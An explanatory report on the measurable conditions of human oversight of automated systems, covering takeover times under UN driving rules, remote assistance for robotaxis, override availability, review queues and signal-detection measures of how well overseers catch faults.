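Only holding the file or passing it to another person keeps a human in the loop. Both cost money because somebody has to cover for absences. A bank that can't afford this may reasonably choose a veto window, but then it needs a maximum response time and should work out how long the window has to be. With a two-hour window, an officer who opens her queue only twice a day will miss most errors, however quickly she reads.

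### Ten seconds on the motorway

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) gives figures for several of these stages. It covers cars that keep their lane by themselves, with the driver on the loop, at up to 130 km/h on roads that have a physical barrier between the two directions and no pedestrians or cyclists.

When the car reaches something it can't handle, it issues a "transition demand", a request that the driver take over. It must make the request more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which normally means slowing to a standstill with the hazard lights on. It must wait at least 10 seconds after the request before beginning the manoeuvre, unless there is a severe failure, in which case it may begin at once.

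The 10 seconds are therefore the minimum time the car must wait for the driver to respond, not a deadline for the driver to avert danger, because the car must keep driving safely while it waits. In effect, the regulation sets a timeout after which the car stops by itself if the driver hasn't responded.

The regulation sets different timing rules for planned and unplanned events. Before a planned event, such as the motorway exit, the car must request a takeover early enough that it could still stop beforehand if nobody took over. At 130 km/h a car covers 36 metres a second, so it travels 361 metres during a 10-second wait. In a normal minimum risk manoeuvre, the car must aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. Stopping at that rate takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres. A car that holds its speed while it waits must therefore make the request at least about 520 metres before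 the exit. For an unplanned event, such as a load falling from a truck, the car must make the request as soon as it detects the problem, which may be less than 520 metres away.

Other rules reduce the time the driver needs to respond. The car must cut off films and games on its own displays as soon as it asks her to take over. It must also check beforehand that she is able to respond. If she leaves her seat for more than a second or unbuckles her belt, the car must ask her to take over. It must treat her as unavailable unless at least two separate signs, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls, have shown within the last 30 seconds that she is available. If it finds her unavailable, it warns her, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it asks her to take over.

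If a driver faints just after her last sign of attention, a car built to the slowest permitted timings would warn her after 30 seconds, prompt her to take over after 45 and begin to stop after 55 at the earliest. At 130 km/h, it would have travelled about two kilometres by then. This delay is acceptable only because the car can drive that far safely without her.

Cars with driver assistance don't offer that protection. Under UN Regulation 171, such a system helps with the driving but doesn't take it over completely, and "the responsibility remains with the driver". In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, the European Transport Safety Council objects to asking people to watch a machine for long periods and then intervene in a split second. The objection seems right to the extent that a driver with her hands off the wheel has to notice problems herself. She doesn't get 10 seconds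 to respond after an alert, and there may be no alert if the software doesn't detect its own mistake.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) pooled 129 studies of drivers taking back control. The average takeover time was just under three seconds. Drivers were quicker when the situation was urgent, the car alerted them with sound or vibration, or they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower when holding a phone or other device.

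Ten seconds may leave less spare time than that average suggests. Many takeover experiments put people in a simulator, with a hazard a few seconds ahead and several takeovers in one session. Drivers outside the laboratory may not have had a takeover request for weeks, so they may respond more slowly.

*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured how long drivers take to resume control when there is no emergency. In a simulator, 26 drivers on a motorway either watched the system or read a magazine until the car asked them to take over. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Drivers who were reading were slower than those who were watching, and their times varied more. The slowest response took about two and a half times the UN regulation's minimum wait of 10 seconds, so a car that began its manoeuvre after exactly 10 seconds would already have been braking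 when that driver took over.

Some of the slow drivers were probably taking their time because they had no need to hurry, so the longest times don't show how quickly they would respond in an emergency. They do show the delays a car must be designed to handle. Eriksson and Stanton argued that designers should allow for the range of drivers rather than design for the mean or median, the same point as in the log-normal example.

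Drivers can also have their hands on the wheel before they are fully in control. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson, Lai and colleagues, 2014), a simulator study, found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering, whether the automation switched off at regular intervals or only after they had looked away from the road for too long. A test that stops timing when the driver touches the wheel would miss nearly all of that period.

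It's hard to say which figure should be the response-time target. If the driver only has to brake in a straight line, the first few seconds may matter most. If she has to merge into heavy traffic, she needs to steer stably, and 10 seconds is rather short. The UN regulation partly addresses this by setting conditions for when the car may hand over control. If the driver grasps the wheel in response to a request, the car may hand over only if it also confirms that she is attentive. She can still take control herself by steering, braking or accelerating firmly enough.

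### The new UN rules

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-standards forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two versions, for two groups of countries. One is the draft Regulation 185, which the United Nations (2026) notified governments of on 30 July. It will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027. The other is a global technical regulation, which each country has to adopt into its own law, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency.

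The new rules distinguish cars that rely on a "fallback user", a person who must take over on request, from cars that don't. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the car-security company AUTOCRYPT, a car with a fallback user verifies that the person is ready before it hands over control, and brings itself to a safe, controlled state if nobody responds.

Draft guidance gives more detail on what "ready" means. Proposals listed by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs (2026) concern whether the user is looking at the area relevant to driving, which they divide into the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instruments. Depending on the situation, the user may need to have looked at only one of these or at several. This comes closer to testing diagnosis than a check for blinking does, since a driver who hasn't looked in the mirror can't know what is behind her.

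According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its written safety case and monitoring on the road than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". The manufacturer may therefore have to justify its own choice of how many people to test.

Showing that late responses are rare takes a large test. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of drivers respond too late, a manufacturer would need to test 299 drivers and have all of them respond in time. With 26 drivers and no late responses, it could rule out only rates above about 11%. One proposal in the draft guidance encourages manufacturers to show how they calculated the number of participants and to choose participants who resemble real users, not just engineers. Another proposal removed references to user numbers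 and sample-size methods from the explanation of how much testing of the fallback response is sufficient. Guidance creates no obligations, so a manufacturer could still argue for a small test.

### Help from a distance

A robotaxi may have nobody on board who can drive, so it gets help from a person over a mobile network. That person usually doesn't steer. Under the definitions of the French government's transport directorate (DGITM, 2024), a remote intervention operator "shall not drive the fully automated vehicle", and the automated system keeps driving throughout. The operator might, for example, permit the car to pass a parked lorry.

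A published delay for such a service may cover only one stage of the response. Suppose the network takes a quarter of a second in each direction, the operator opens the request after 3 seconds, and she needs another 10 to understand the scene and choose an answer. Her advice reaches the car after 13.5 seconds. Halving the network delay would save only a quarter of a second. The company could truthfully say that it answers calls within 3 seconds, although the car waits more than four times as long for help.

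When a car is stopped behind a parked lorry, a 13.5-second wait is a nuisance to its passengers and the traffic behind. A car moving at 50 km/h would travel 188 metres in that time. Remote assistance of this kind can therefore help a car that has already stopped or slowed down, but it is too slow to prevent an imminent collision. The company needs a maximum response time that reflects where its cars stop, because a one-minute wait that may be harmless in a quiet side street could be fatal on a level crossing.

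The draft UN regulation uses "remote" 19 times but defines only remote termination, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The working group lists remote assistance among the subjects that the first version doesn't address. Until the group returns to it, national rules and the companies themselves will probably set the limit on how long a robotaxi may wait for an answer.

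### When no human response fits

Sometimes the time available is shorter than anyone's response time. Suppose a lorry drops its load 90 metres ahead of a car travelling at 130 km/h. Braking as hard as a dry road allows, at about 9 metres per second squared, the car needs 72 metres to stop. To avoid the load, it must start braking within the first 18 metres, which it covers in half a second. Without braking, it would reach the load in 2.5 seconds, so a driver who takes 3 seconds to look up and take over would hit the load before braking at all.

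Neither training nor a better alarm can close a gap like this, so the machine must act by itself. Regulation 157 requires an emergency manoeuvre when gentler braking can no longer avoid a collision, with full braking if necessary. If the driver tries to switch the system off, the regulation allows but does not require the car to delay this until the danger has passed. The delay applies only to switching off. The driver can override the system at any time, according to the regulation's introduction, but half a second is too short for her to do so.

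The machine also needs a safe state to end in. For a car this is usually a standstill, but the UK government's *Revised monitoring and control tests and assessment of ALKS against those tests* notes that a vehicle stopping in its lane is a risk to those approaching from behind. Regulation 157 calls for the stopping place with the least risk in the circumstances, which can be the hard shoulder if the car is able to change lanes. After a minimum risk manoeuvre, the car may not move off again without a person's input. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal from the engineering body SAE, says that cars with and without a fallback user must meet the same standard and aim to stop in a safe location.

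Military planners face the same problem with hypersonic missiles. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, prefer "management by consent", in which the operator approves each step, to "management by exception", in which the operator intervenes only when something looks wrong. They think approving each step keeps people mentally engaged and so reduces automation bias. But they make an exception for when the time to respond approaches zero, so their preference doesn't cover the fastest attacks, where the pressure to leave people out is greatest.

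People can still control such a system beforehand. Baum and Laux count it as anticipatory oversight when someone adjusts how sensitive a car's emergency braking is, or at what distance it triggers, perhaps within legal limits. A car with more sensitive braking will hit fewer obstacles, but it will also brake hard for shadows and plastic bags, and a car close behind may run into it. Whoever chooses the setting has to weigh those two risks in advance, but can take as much time as they need.

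## When can a person really override the system?

To override a system, the overseer needs enough time, a control that works, the authority to use it and enough spare capacity to reach the case. Each of these may be in place on most days, yet at least one can often be missing. As a result, a stop button that works 99.9% of the time may be usable on only about three of every four occasions when somebody needs it.

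### Four different powers

"Override" can mean disregarding an output, replacing it, reversing its effects or bringing the whole system to a safe state. An overseer may have some of these powers without the others.

The loan officer disregards an output when she keeps the software's "refuse" from affecting the case. In the HITL bank she only has to withhold her signature, while in the HOTL bank she has to stop the letter. Either way the applicant still has no decision, so the bank needs another way to make one, such as having a colleague decide from the payslips.

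She replaces the output when she changes "refuse" to "lend" and the bank pays out. This takes more than disregarding the output, because the rest of the bank's software has to accept her answer. Some systems can reject a person's instruction. For his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, US Senator Edward J. Markey questioned seven driverless-car companies about the staff who help their cars remotely. All seven said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Someone whose instruction the car can reject is advising it, not overriding it. The companies have a reason for this design, since a remote worker may be looking at an outdated picture. But the cars don't reject every mistake. US accident investigators found that a Waymo robotaxi illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant.

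Reversing the effects of an output is harder than reversing the output itself. If a bank refuses a car loan and then approves it on Thursday, the approval doesn't restore a job the applicant lost on Wednesday because they had no car. A count of reversals may therefore overstate how much harm the bank has undone.

The last power is to stop the system safely. Switching off is usually enough for a lending system, but not for an automated insulin pump, in which software adjusts the dose to the wearer's blood sugar. If the software starts to misjudge doses, the wearer has good reason to stop it, but someone with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill within hours without insulin. The safe state is therefore a simpler mode that keeps delivering a preset dose.

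The powers also differ in how much else they disrupt. Suppose the bank's only control halts all lending. The officer would have to hold up the day's other 209 applicants to stop one wrongful refusal, so she would probably let the refusal stand. Gaube and colleagues include the effort and economic cost of an intervention among the factors that determine whether it is feasible. It makes sense to measure availability separately for each power, since a bank could have a stop button that works very well and no practical way to correct a single letter.

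### Calculating override availability

Override availability, the share of needed overrides that a person could make in time, is the product of four probabilities:

Availability = P(control works) × P(competent person present) × P(that person is free to use it) × P(override takes effect in time)

Each probability is conditional on the ones before it. For example, the probability that the person is free to act covers only occasions when the control works and someone competent is present. "Competent" means trained and authorised for this system. "Free" means that neither other work nor a manager's instruction prevents the person from acting.

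With invented figures, 1,000 occasions shrink like this:

| Condition | Probability, given those above | Occasions left |
|---|---|---|
| The control works | 99.9% | 999 |
| A competent person is present | 95% | 949 |
| That person is free to use it | 90% | 854 |
| The override takes effect in time | 90% | 769 |

Availability is 77%, so the override fails on 231 of every 1,000 occasions. Only one of those failures comes from the control itself, so the provider could still truthfully advertise 99.9% uptime. Making the control ten times as reliable would prevent less than one failure per 1,000 occasions. Having the person free on 95% of occasions instead of 90% would prevent about 43.

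The percentages must be based on the occasions that need an override, not on all working hours. If someone competent is present 95% of the time, but faults tend to follow software updates at night, when the desk is staffed only half the time, the right figure is closer to 50%, and availability drops to 40%. Having two people present doesn't necessarily help. When Gaube and colleagues tried their oversight framework on a hiring system, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the job to the other.

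Availability is also only an upper limit on the share of faults that oversight stops, because it doesn't measure whether the person notices a fault and decides to act. If availability is 77% and the officer catches two-thirds of the faults she is able to stop, she stops about half of all faults.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, covers most of these factors. Its questions include whether override buttons are easy to reach and whether operators can halt the entire system without fear of reprisal. Others are whether operators are spared other tasks while overseeing, whether each shift has a maximum workload, and whether the institution measures average reaction time. However, the checklist sets no values for workload or reaction time. An average can also hide the slowest responses, and a limit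 per shift doesn't prevent a rush within the shift.

### How a queue builds up

Suppose one reviewer needs two minutes per alert on average, so she can handle 30 an hour. At 24 alerts an hour, she is busy 80% of the time, and an alert takes an average of 10 minutes from arrival to completion. At 28 an hour, about 17% more, she is busy 93% of the time and the average triples to 30 minutes.

These figures come from the simplest standard model of a queue, in which the mean time to completion is 1/(μ − λ), where μ is the number of alerts she can handle per hour and λ is the number that arrive per hour. The result is 1/6 of an hour at 24 alerts per hour and 1/2 an hour at 28. The model assumes that alerts arrive at random at a steady average rate and that handling times follow an exponential distribution, with many short cases and a few long ones. It also assumes a single reviewer who takes alerts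 in order, never takes a break and has been working long enough for the queue to settle.

Real delays may be shorter or longer. If every alert took exactly two minutes, the means would fall to 6 and 16 minutes. Alerts that arrive in bursts would make the delays longer. Once 30 or more arrive each hour, the queue in the model keeps growing, so there is no stable average.

Availability depends on the share of alerts that she completes too late. In this model, the share that takes longer than time t is e^(−(μ − λ)t). With a half-hour veto window, she completes 5% of alerts too late at 24 alerts an hour and 37% at 28. If the other three probabilities stay as in the table, availability falls from 81% to 54%, even though the button and the reviewer are unchanged.

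At 28 alerts an hour, a second reviewer would cut the mean response time from 30 minutes to about two and a half. Each reviewer would then be busy only 47% of the time, and the idle time would leave them available for new alerts. A bank that keeps its reviewers fully occupied should expect many of their overrides to come too late.

A daily quota doesn't solve this. A limit of 168 alerts in a seven-hour shift averages 24 an hour, but if 60 arrive in the first hour, the reviewer will still have about 30 left when it ends, and the last of them will wait roughly another hour. The limit has to apply to shorter periods, and the bank needs a rule for what happens when alerts exceed it.

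*SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents, proposes such a rule. The designer must state how long each kind of action remains reversible, and the queue for human decisions must be short enough for someone to decide within that time. If it isn't, the system refuses the action. *SARC* describes escalation without a bound as "deferred autonomy" rather than human oversight. Refusing by default works well for an unusual payment, but it would be a bad rule for the insulin pump, where withholding a dose is itself dangerous.

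Reviewers can also shorten a queue by checking less. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a team that reviews AI drafts and handles the rest of the work, so each extra minute spent on one draft delays everything behind it. In the model, reviewers become more selective about what they check as the queue grows, and check more when errors are more serious. This can be a reasonable use of scarce time, but it also means that a bank could meet its response-time target on a busy day only because its officers had stopped reading. The bank therefore has to track the hit rate as well as the delay.

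### When the queue failed in San Francisco

A real queue of this kind backed up in December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm before they proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day. A spike in confirmation requests created a backlog that delayed some responses, which added to congestion on already jammed streets. Waymo temporarily suspended the service.

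By early 2026, about 70 remote assistants were on duty at a time for some 3,000 autonomous cars, or one for every 43 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That may be plenty on a normal day. The real request times and rates are secret, but in a hypothetical case where each request took a minute, 70 assistants could answer 4,200 an hour. If 1,000 cars each sent a request every ten minutes, the assistants would receive 6,000 an hour. Most of the companies gave the senator figures for network delay, but all seven refused to disclose how often their remote staff help, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, so outsiders can't work out how close a company runs to full load.

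The blackout also shows why the probabilities have to be conditional. The power cut that produced the extra requests also kept the assistants busy, so their average availability over the year was a poor guide to their availability during the blackout. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith raises the possibility that a power cut could also take down the wireless network, in which case no assistant could reach any car. Smith also suspects that companies sort and assign requests badly when demand exceeds capacity, which can make delays compound. This is speculation in Waymo's case, since the company attributes its backlog to the spike in requests and doesn't describe how it sorts them. Still, Smith points out that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, in which case answering requests in order of arrival could be the wrong policy.

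The waiting cars weren't necessarily in a safe state either, since some appeared to have stopped in intersections and active traffic lanes. Smith wants the industry's definition of a safe stop to include a minimum standard. Most of the assistants were present and competent to give advice, but had no power to move a car that was blocking an intersection. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that only one US-based response team could move a stopped vehicle.

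Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, Fortune (2025) reported. Waymo's main technical remedy was nevertheless a software update that gives the cars information about power cuts so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. The cars then need human confirmation less often, which shortens the queue. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation check out of caution when its fleet was smaller. If the cars handle dark signals well, the update is probably better than hiring for a rare emergency, but it leaves fewer decisions with a human in the loop.

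### What the person needs besides a control

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

- **Causal power:** she can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and choose a remedy.
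- **Self-control:** she can decide on a course of action and carry it out, which exhaustion or a mind-numbing job may prevent.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other people's interests.

Without causal power, an overseer may have only "pseudo-options", controls that seem to work but change nothing. A broken stop button is one example. Another would be a text box where a loan officer can type "lend" but which the letter-writing software never reads. Sterz and colleagues add that an option that appears for only a split second may also give the overseer no causal power, because she can't use it in time.

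The availability calculation mostly measures causal power. An officer could have 100% availability and still be ineffective if her screen shows a score but no payslips, or if her bonus depends on how many files she closes.

Measures that help with one condition can harm another. If the officer has to justify her decisions, she may pay closer attention. But if she must write a report only when she overrides the system, agreeing with it takes less work, and Sterz and colleagues warn that she may stop overriding. A bank could reduce this effect by also asking for reasons on a random sample of approvals.

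Sterz and colleagues think the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. On this view, an officer who couldn't stop a wrongful refusal isn't to blame for it, even if her name is on the file. Organisations sometimes blame her anyway. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", who absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology's reputation.

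The conditions are deliberately vague about how much knowledge or power is "sufficient", because overseeing a factory robot and overseeing a university admissions tool require different amounts. This makes them useful for finding the weak point in an oversight arrangement, but they can't show that the arrangement is good enough until somebody sets a figure for what is sufficient.

### Authority on paper

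Organisations often take these conditions for granted. The EDPS TechDispatch *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes twelve mistaken assumptions, six of which directly concern overriding the system: that the system will hand unusual cases to a person, and that operators have the authority to decide, have suitable tools, know what to do, are in a fit state to do it, and have the right intentions.

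The other six assumptions are more general. Organisations assume that the system will meet only the conditions its designers foresaw, that automation leaves human judgement unaffected, and that a decision isn't automated if a person supervises it. They also assume that people and machines do better together, that explanations improve oversight, and that oversight can make up for a defective system.

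The EDPS illustrates the need for authority with the algorithm that England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used to adjust school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied, even if its members understood the problem.

Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm in Poland's job centres sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In an office with a ban, an adviser was present and the control worked, but she wasn't free to use it, so the override's availability was zero. A technical test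 of the software would not have revealed this.

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, the failure of human oversight was one of intentions. The scheme compared tax records with what welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices when the two differed. Employees were supposed to review the notices, and the EDPS says they had the theoretical power and understanding to override. But many processed the notices without a proper check because performance targets rewarded volume. Management had set those targets, so it is a little unfair to call this a problem of the operators' intentions, and training staff to be more conscientious would have left the targets in place.

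### What overseers ask for

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked people about overseeing an AI system just after they had tried it. Twelve computer scientists and psychologists with grading experience, in groups of three, checked an AI system's marking of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Most started by regrading every answer themselves and comparing their grades with the AI's, but soon found they couldn't finish that way. One participant said the layout looked so much like an ordinary exam that they fell back into old habits.

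Afterwards the participants described four needs. They wanted to know their exact role and responsibilities, and to understand the AI's strengths, weaknesses and reasoning. They wanted their contribution to matter, for example by correcting the AI when it wrongly failed a student. They also wanted contact with other overseers, and some wanted to discuss cases with the AI as if it were a colleague. Faas and colleagues caution that a humanlike AI might increase bias.

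Only the wish for understanding corresponds closely to what Article 14 requires of a provider. The others depend largely on how the deployer organises the work, and they also affect whether people use the powers they have. One participant felt bad about taking away points that the AI had wrongly awarded, because the student would have kept them if nobody had looked. An overseer who feels this way may correct errors that hurt the person being assessed and leave the ones that help. At a bank, she might reverse wrongful loan refusals but still let ruinous loans through.

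When the groups designed their own screens, two gave up some control by leaving out the accept and reject buttons for individual tests, so that they wouldn't slide back into grading everything. One group separated finding errors from fixing them. The study had only twelve participants, aged 20 to 32, and a single short exercise, so it can show what overseers would like but not whether these designs would help them catch more errors. Separating finding from fixing also adds a step before a correction takes effect. The delay hardly matters for exam marks that go out next week, but it could use up most of a two-hour veto window.

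## How is the detection of anomalies measured?

An overseer can override a faulty output only if she notices the fault. To measure how well she does this, a tester compares the outputs she flags with those that are actually faulty. This gives her hit rate, the share of faulty outputs she flags, and her false-alarm rate, the share of sound outputs she flags. The tester also needs to know how common faults are, because when they are rare, even a good overseer will be wrong about most of what she flags.

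### Six wrong flags in every seven

Suppose a bank's software makes 10,000 lending decisions and 1% of them are faulty. The overseer has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| | Faulty decisions | Sound decisions |
|---|---|---|
| She flags it | 80 (hits) | 495 (false alarms) |
| She doesn't flag it | 20 (misses) | 9,405 (rightly left alone) |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 |

She raises 575 flags, of which 80 are right. The share of flags that are right is her precision, here 14%. It is so low because there are 99 sound decisions for every faulty one, so 5% of the sound ones far outnumber 80% of the faulty ones. If p is the share of outputs that are faulty, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then:

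Precision = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

If only 0.1% of decisions are faulty, she catches 8 of the 10 faults and still raises about 500 false alarms. Fewer than 2% of her flags are then correct, although she is as good at the job as before. If a provider makes its model ten times more reliable, she therefore raises nearly as many flags but has far fewer faults to find. For half of her flags to be correct, her false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.8% if 1% of decisions are faulty, and to 0.08% if 0.1% are.

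Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these measures. The overseer in the table judges 94.9% of decisions correctly, but someone who never flagged anything would judge 99% correctly.

A target for detection should state the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the expected share of faults. If a contract requires only an 80% hit rate, an officer can meet it by flagging four files out of five at random. A limit on false alarms prevents this. The expected share of faults, combined with the two rates, shows how many flags to expect and how many will be right.

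In ordinary use, the bank can count the flags and check which were right, but it can't count the 20 misses, because nobody has noticed them. Measuring hit rates therefore usually requires seeded errors or a second, independent check of decisions that the overseer didn't flag.

### Telling faults apart and deciding when to flag

An overseer who flags more files may have become better at spotting faults, or just more suspicious. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose separating the two with signal detection theory, which distinguishes sensitivity (how well a person can detect errors) from response bias (how readily they report an error on given evidence).

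One way to picture this is that every file arouses some suspicion in the loan officer. Faulty files arouse more on average, but some look fine, and some files without faults look odd. She flags every file that arouses suspicion above a certain threshold. If she lowers the threshold, she catches more faults but also raises more false alarms. To catch more faults without raising more false alarms, she has to get better at telling the two kinds of file apart, which she might do if her screen also showed the payslips.

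Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the usual formulas for sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), and the threshold, written c:

- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a percentage into the matching point on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.842 and 5% becomes −1.645. The overseer in the example has a d′ of 0.842 + 1.645 = 2.49 and a c of 0.40. Someone who flags at random has a d′ of zero. A positive c means a reluctance to flag, and a negative c a readiness to. (Machine-learning researchers often use "sensitivity" for the hit rate itself, so the word needs checking whenever it appears in a product description.)

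With d′ fixed at 2.49 and 100 faults among 10,000 decisions, different thresholds give very different results:

| Threshold (c) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Faults caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.08 | 56% | 1% | 56 | 99 | 36% |
| 0.40 | 80% | 5% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| −0.40 | 95% | 20% | 95 | 1,980 | 5% |

Going from the top row to the middle one adds about 17 false alarms for each extra fault caught, and going from the middle to the bottom adds 99. That may be worthwhile if the faults are missed strokes and a false alarm means that a doctor looks at a scan again. It would not be worthwhile for a bank that blocks a customer's card at every false alarm. Somebody has to judge how many false alarms a caught fault is worth, because this can't be determined from statistics.

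These formulas assume that suspicion follows bell curves of the same width for faulty and sound files. They also cannot be used when the hit rate is exactly 100%, because z is then infinite, so testers adjust extreme results slightly before calculating d′.

The design of a screen can change the threshold without changing sensitivity. Benk and Miller had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, some without help and others with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw an AI recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was there, with thresholds 0.19 to 0.34 lower than those of people without help. For the overseer in the example, a drop of 0.34 would nearly double the false alarms, from 495 to about 950, and raise her hit rate from 80% to 88%. People who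 knew more about such puzzles had better sensitivity, but their knowledge did not affect the threshold. The participants were judging word puzzles, not looking for errors in an AI's work, so the size of the shift may not carry over to oversight.

In a more extreme case, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five AI models check a software assistant's restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Some recommendations came with an account of the checks the assistant had supposedly made. Together, the models caught 99.3% of planted errors without an account and 100% with the most detailed one. But as the account grew longer, the worst model's false-alarm rate, the share of sound recommendations it rejected, rose from 58% to 96%. A checker can therefore have a nearly perfect hit rate and still be hardly better than one that rejects everything.

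The false alarms arose partly because some reviews didn't say which restaurant they were about. The models gave this reason for about 60% of the false alarms in that condition. Labelling the reviews cut the false alarms sharply but did not eliminate them. The problem was concentrated in three open-weight models, and two Claude models barely changed. The review that exposed each planted error was always on display, so the near-perfect hit rates don't show how well these models would detect hidden errors.

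### Unusual or wrong

Under Article 14, overseers are expected to detect anomalies, but an anomaly isn't always a fault, and some faults are too regular to look anomalous. An application from a novelist paid in irregular royalties is unusual, but the software may handle it correctly. The bank's misreading of self-employed incomes is a fault, but if it has caused six wrongful refusals a day since the system was installed, that rate will look normal to an overseer.

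This matters for software that learns what is normal from past outputs and flags departures from it. Such software can detect when a model suddenly starts refusing twice as many people, but it is bad at finding errors that were already in the past outputs. If a tester scores it on how many unusual cases it flags, it may do very well and still miss all six refusals. The tester should score it against known faults, including ones that look ordinary.

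To measure detection, someone has to decide what counts as a fault. This is fairly easy when the software has misread a payslip, but there may be no agreed right answer about which candidate deserves an interview. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) imagine a provider of hiring software that sets its own minimum selection rates for minority groups, and ask whether the employer's overseer would have to follow them. If the overseer applies a stricter standard, more of the same decisions count as faults, and her measured hit rate changes even though she flags the same people.

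### Unfairness that no single file shows

An overseer can read every file carefully and still miss unfair treatment of a group. Suppose the bank refuses 30% of applicants from one district and 20% from another. Each refusal may look defensible, since some applicants in both districts can't afford the loan. The difference appears only when somebody adds up the decisions for each district. Gaube and colleagues therefore assign the monitoring of group fairness to a longer-term layer of oversight, which uses data from days or weeks.

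Adding up decisions takes time because small samples vary by chance. With 50 applicants from each district, the bank would see 15 refusals in one and 10 in the other. Even if the software treated both districts alike, a gap at least that large would occur roughly 30% of the time. With 200 applicants from each, the bank would see 60 refusals and 40, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. If 20 people a day apply from each district, collecting that many cases takes ten working days, by which time the bank has refused 60 people in the first district. An officer who has two hours to veto a decision can't detect this kind of fault in that time, however well she reads.

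Even a gap that is clearly not due to chance isn't necessarily unfair. It breaks a rule that both districts should have equal refusal rates, but may not break a rule that applicants who would have repaid should have the same chance of a loan wherever they live. Langer, Baum and Schlicker therefore say that anyone who applies signal detection theory to unfairness must first choose a standard of fairness. Langer, Lazar and Baum add that no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once. A claim that overseers catch 80% of unfair decisions means little unless readers know which definition was used.

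### How long detection takes

Some systems, like the control software of a gas network, run continuously and don't produce separate outputs to sort into a table. For these systems, testers measure detection delay, the time from the first detectable sign of a fault until the overseer or a monitor flags it. They can report false alarms as a number per day or as the average time between them.

A monitor that waits for more evidence raises fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a fault. Suppose it checks a gas network once a minute. Each check has a 40% chance of detecting a fault if there is one and a 1% chance of a false alarm if there isn't. For simplicity, assume the checks are independent.

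| When the monitor raises an alarm | Average delay | Average time between false alarms | Faults detected within five checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one positive check | 2.5 minutes | 100 minutes | 92% |
| After two positive checks in a row | 8.75 minutes | 7 days | 43% |

Fourteen false alarms a day would wear out most control rooms, so the two-check rule is much better on false alarms. But if the pressure becomes dangerous after five minutes, the rule detects fewer than half of the faults in time. A hit rate with no time limit would hide this, because the rule would eventually detect nearly every lasting fault. For systems like these, the useful hit rate is the share of faults detected early enough for the overseer to act. The time allowed for detection is therefore the time before the fault does harm, minus the time the overseer needs for the rest of her response.

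### When software raises the alert and a person judges it

Few organisations can have someone read 10,000 outputs, so software usually picks out the doubtful ones and a person decides which are faulty. If the software flags 90% of faults and the person confirms 80% of those, together they catch 72% (0.9 × 0.8). Of 100 faults, the software misses 10 and the person wrongly dismisses 18.

Even a perfect reviewer couldn't catch more than 90 anomalies in this arrangement, because she never sees the ten that the software misses. Raising her hit rate from 80% to 90% would bring the total caught to 81, while raising the software's from 90% to 95% would bring it only to 76.

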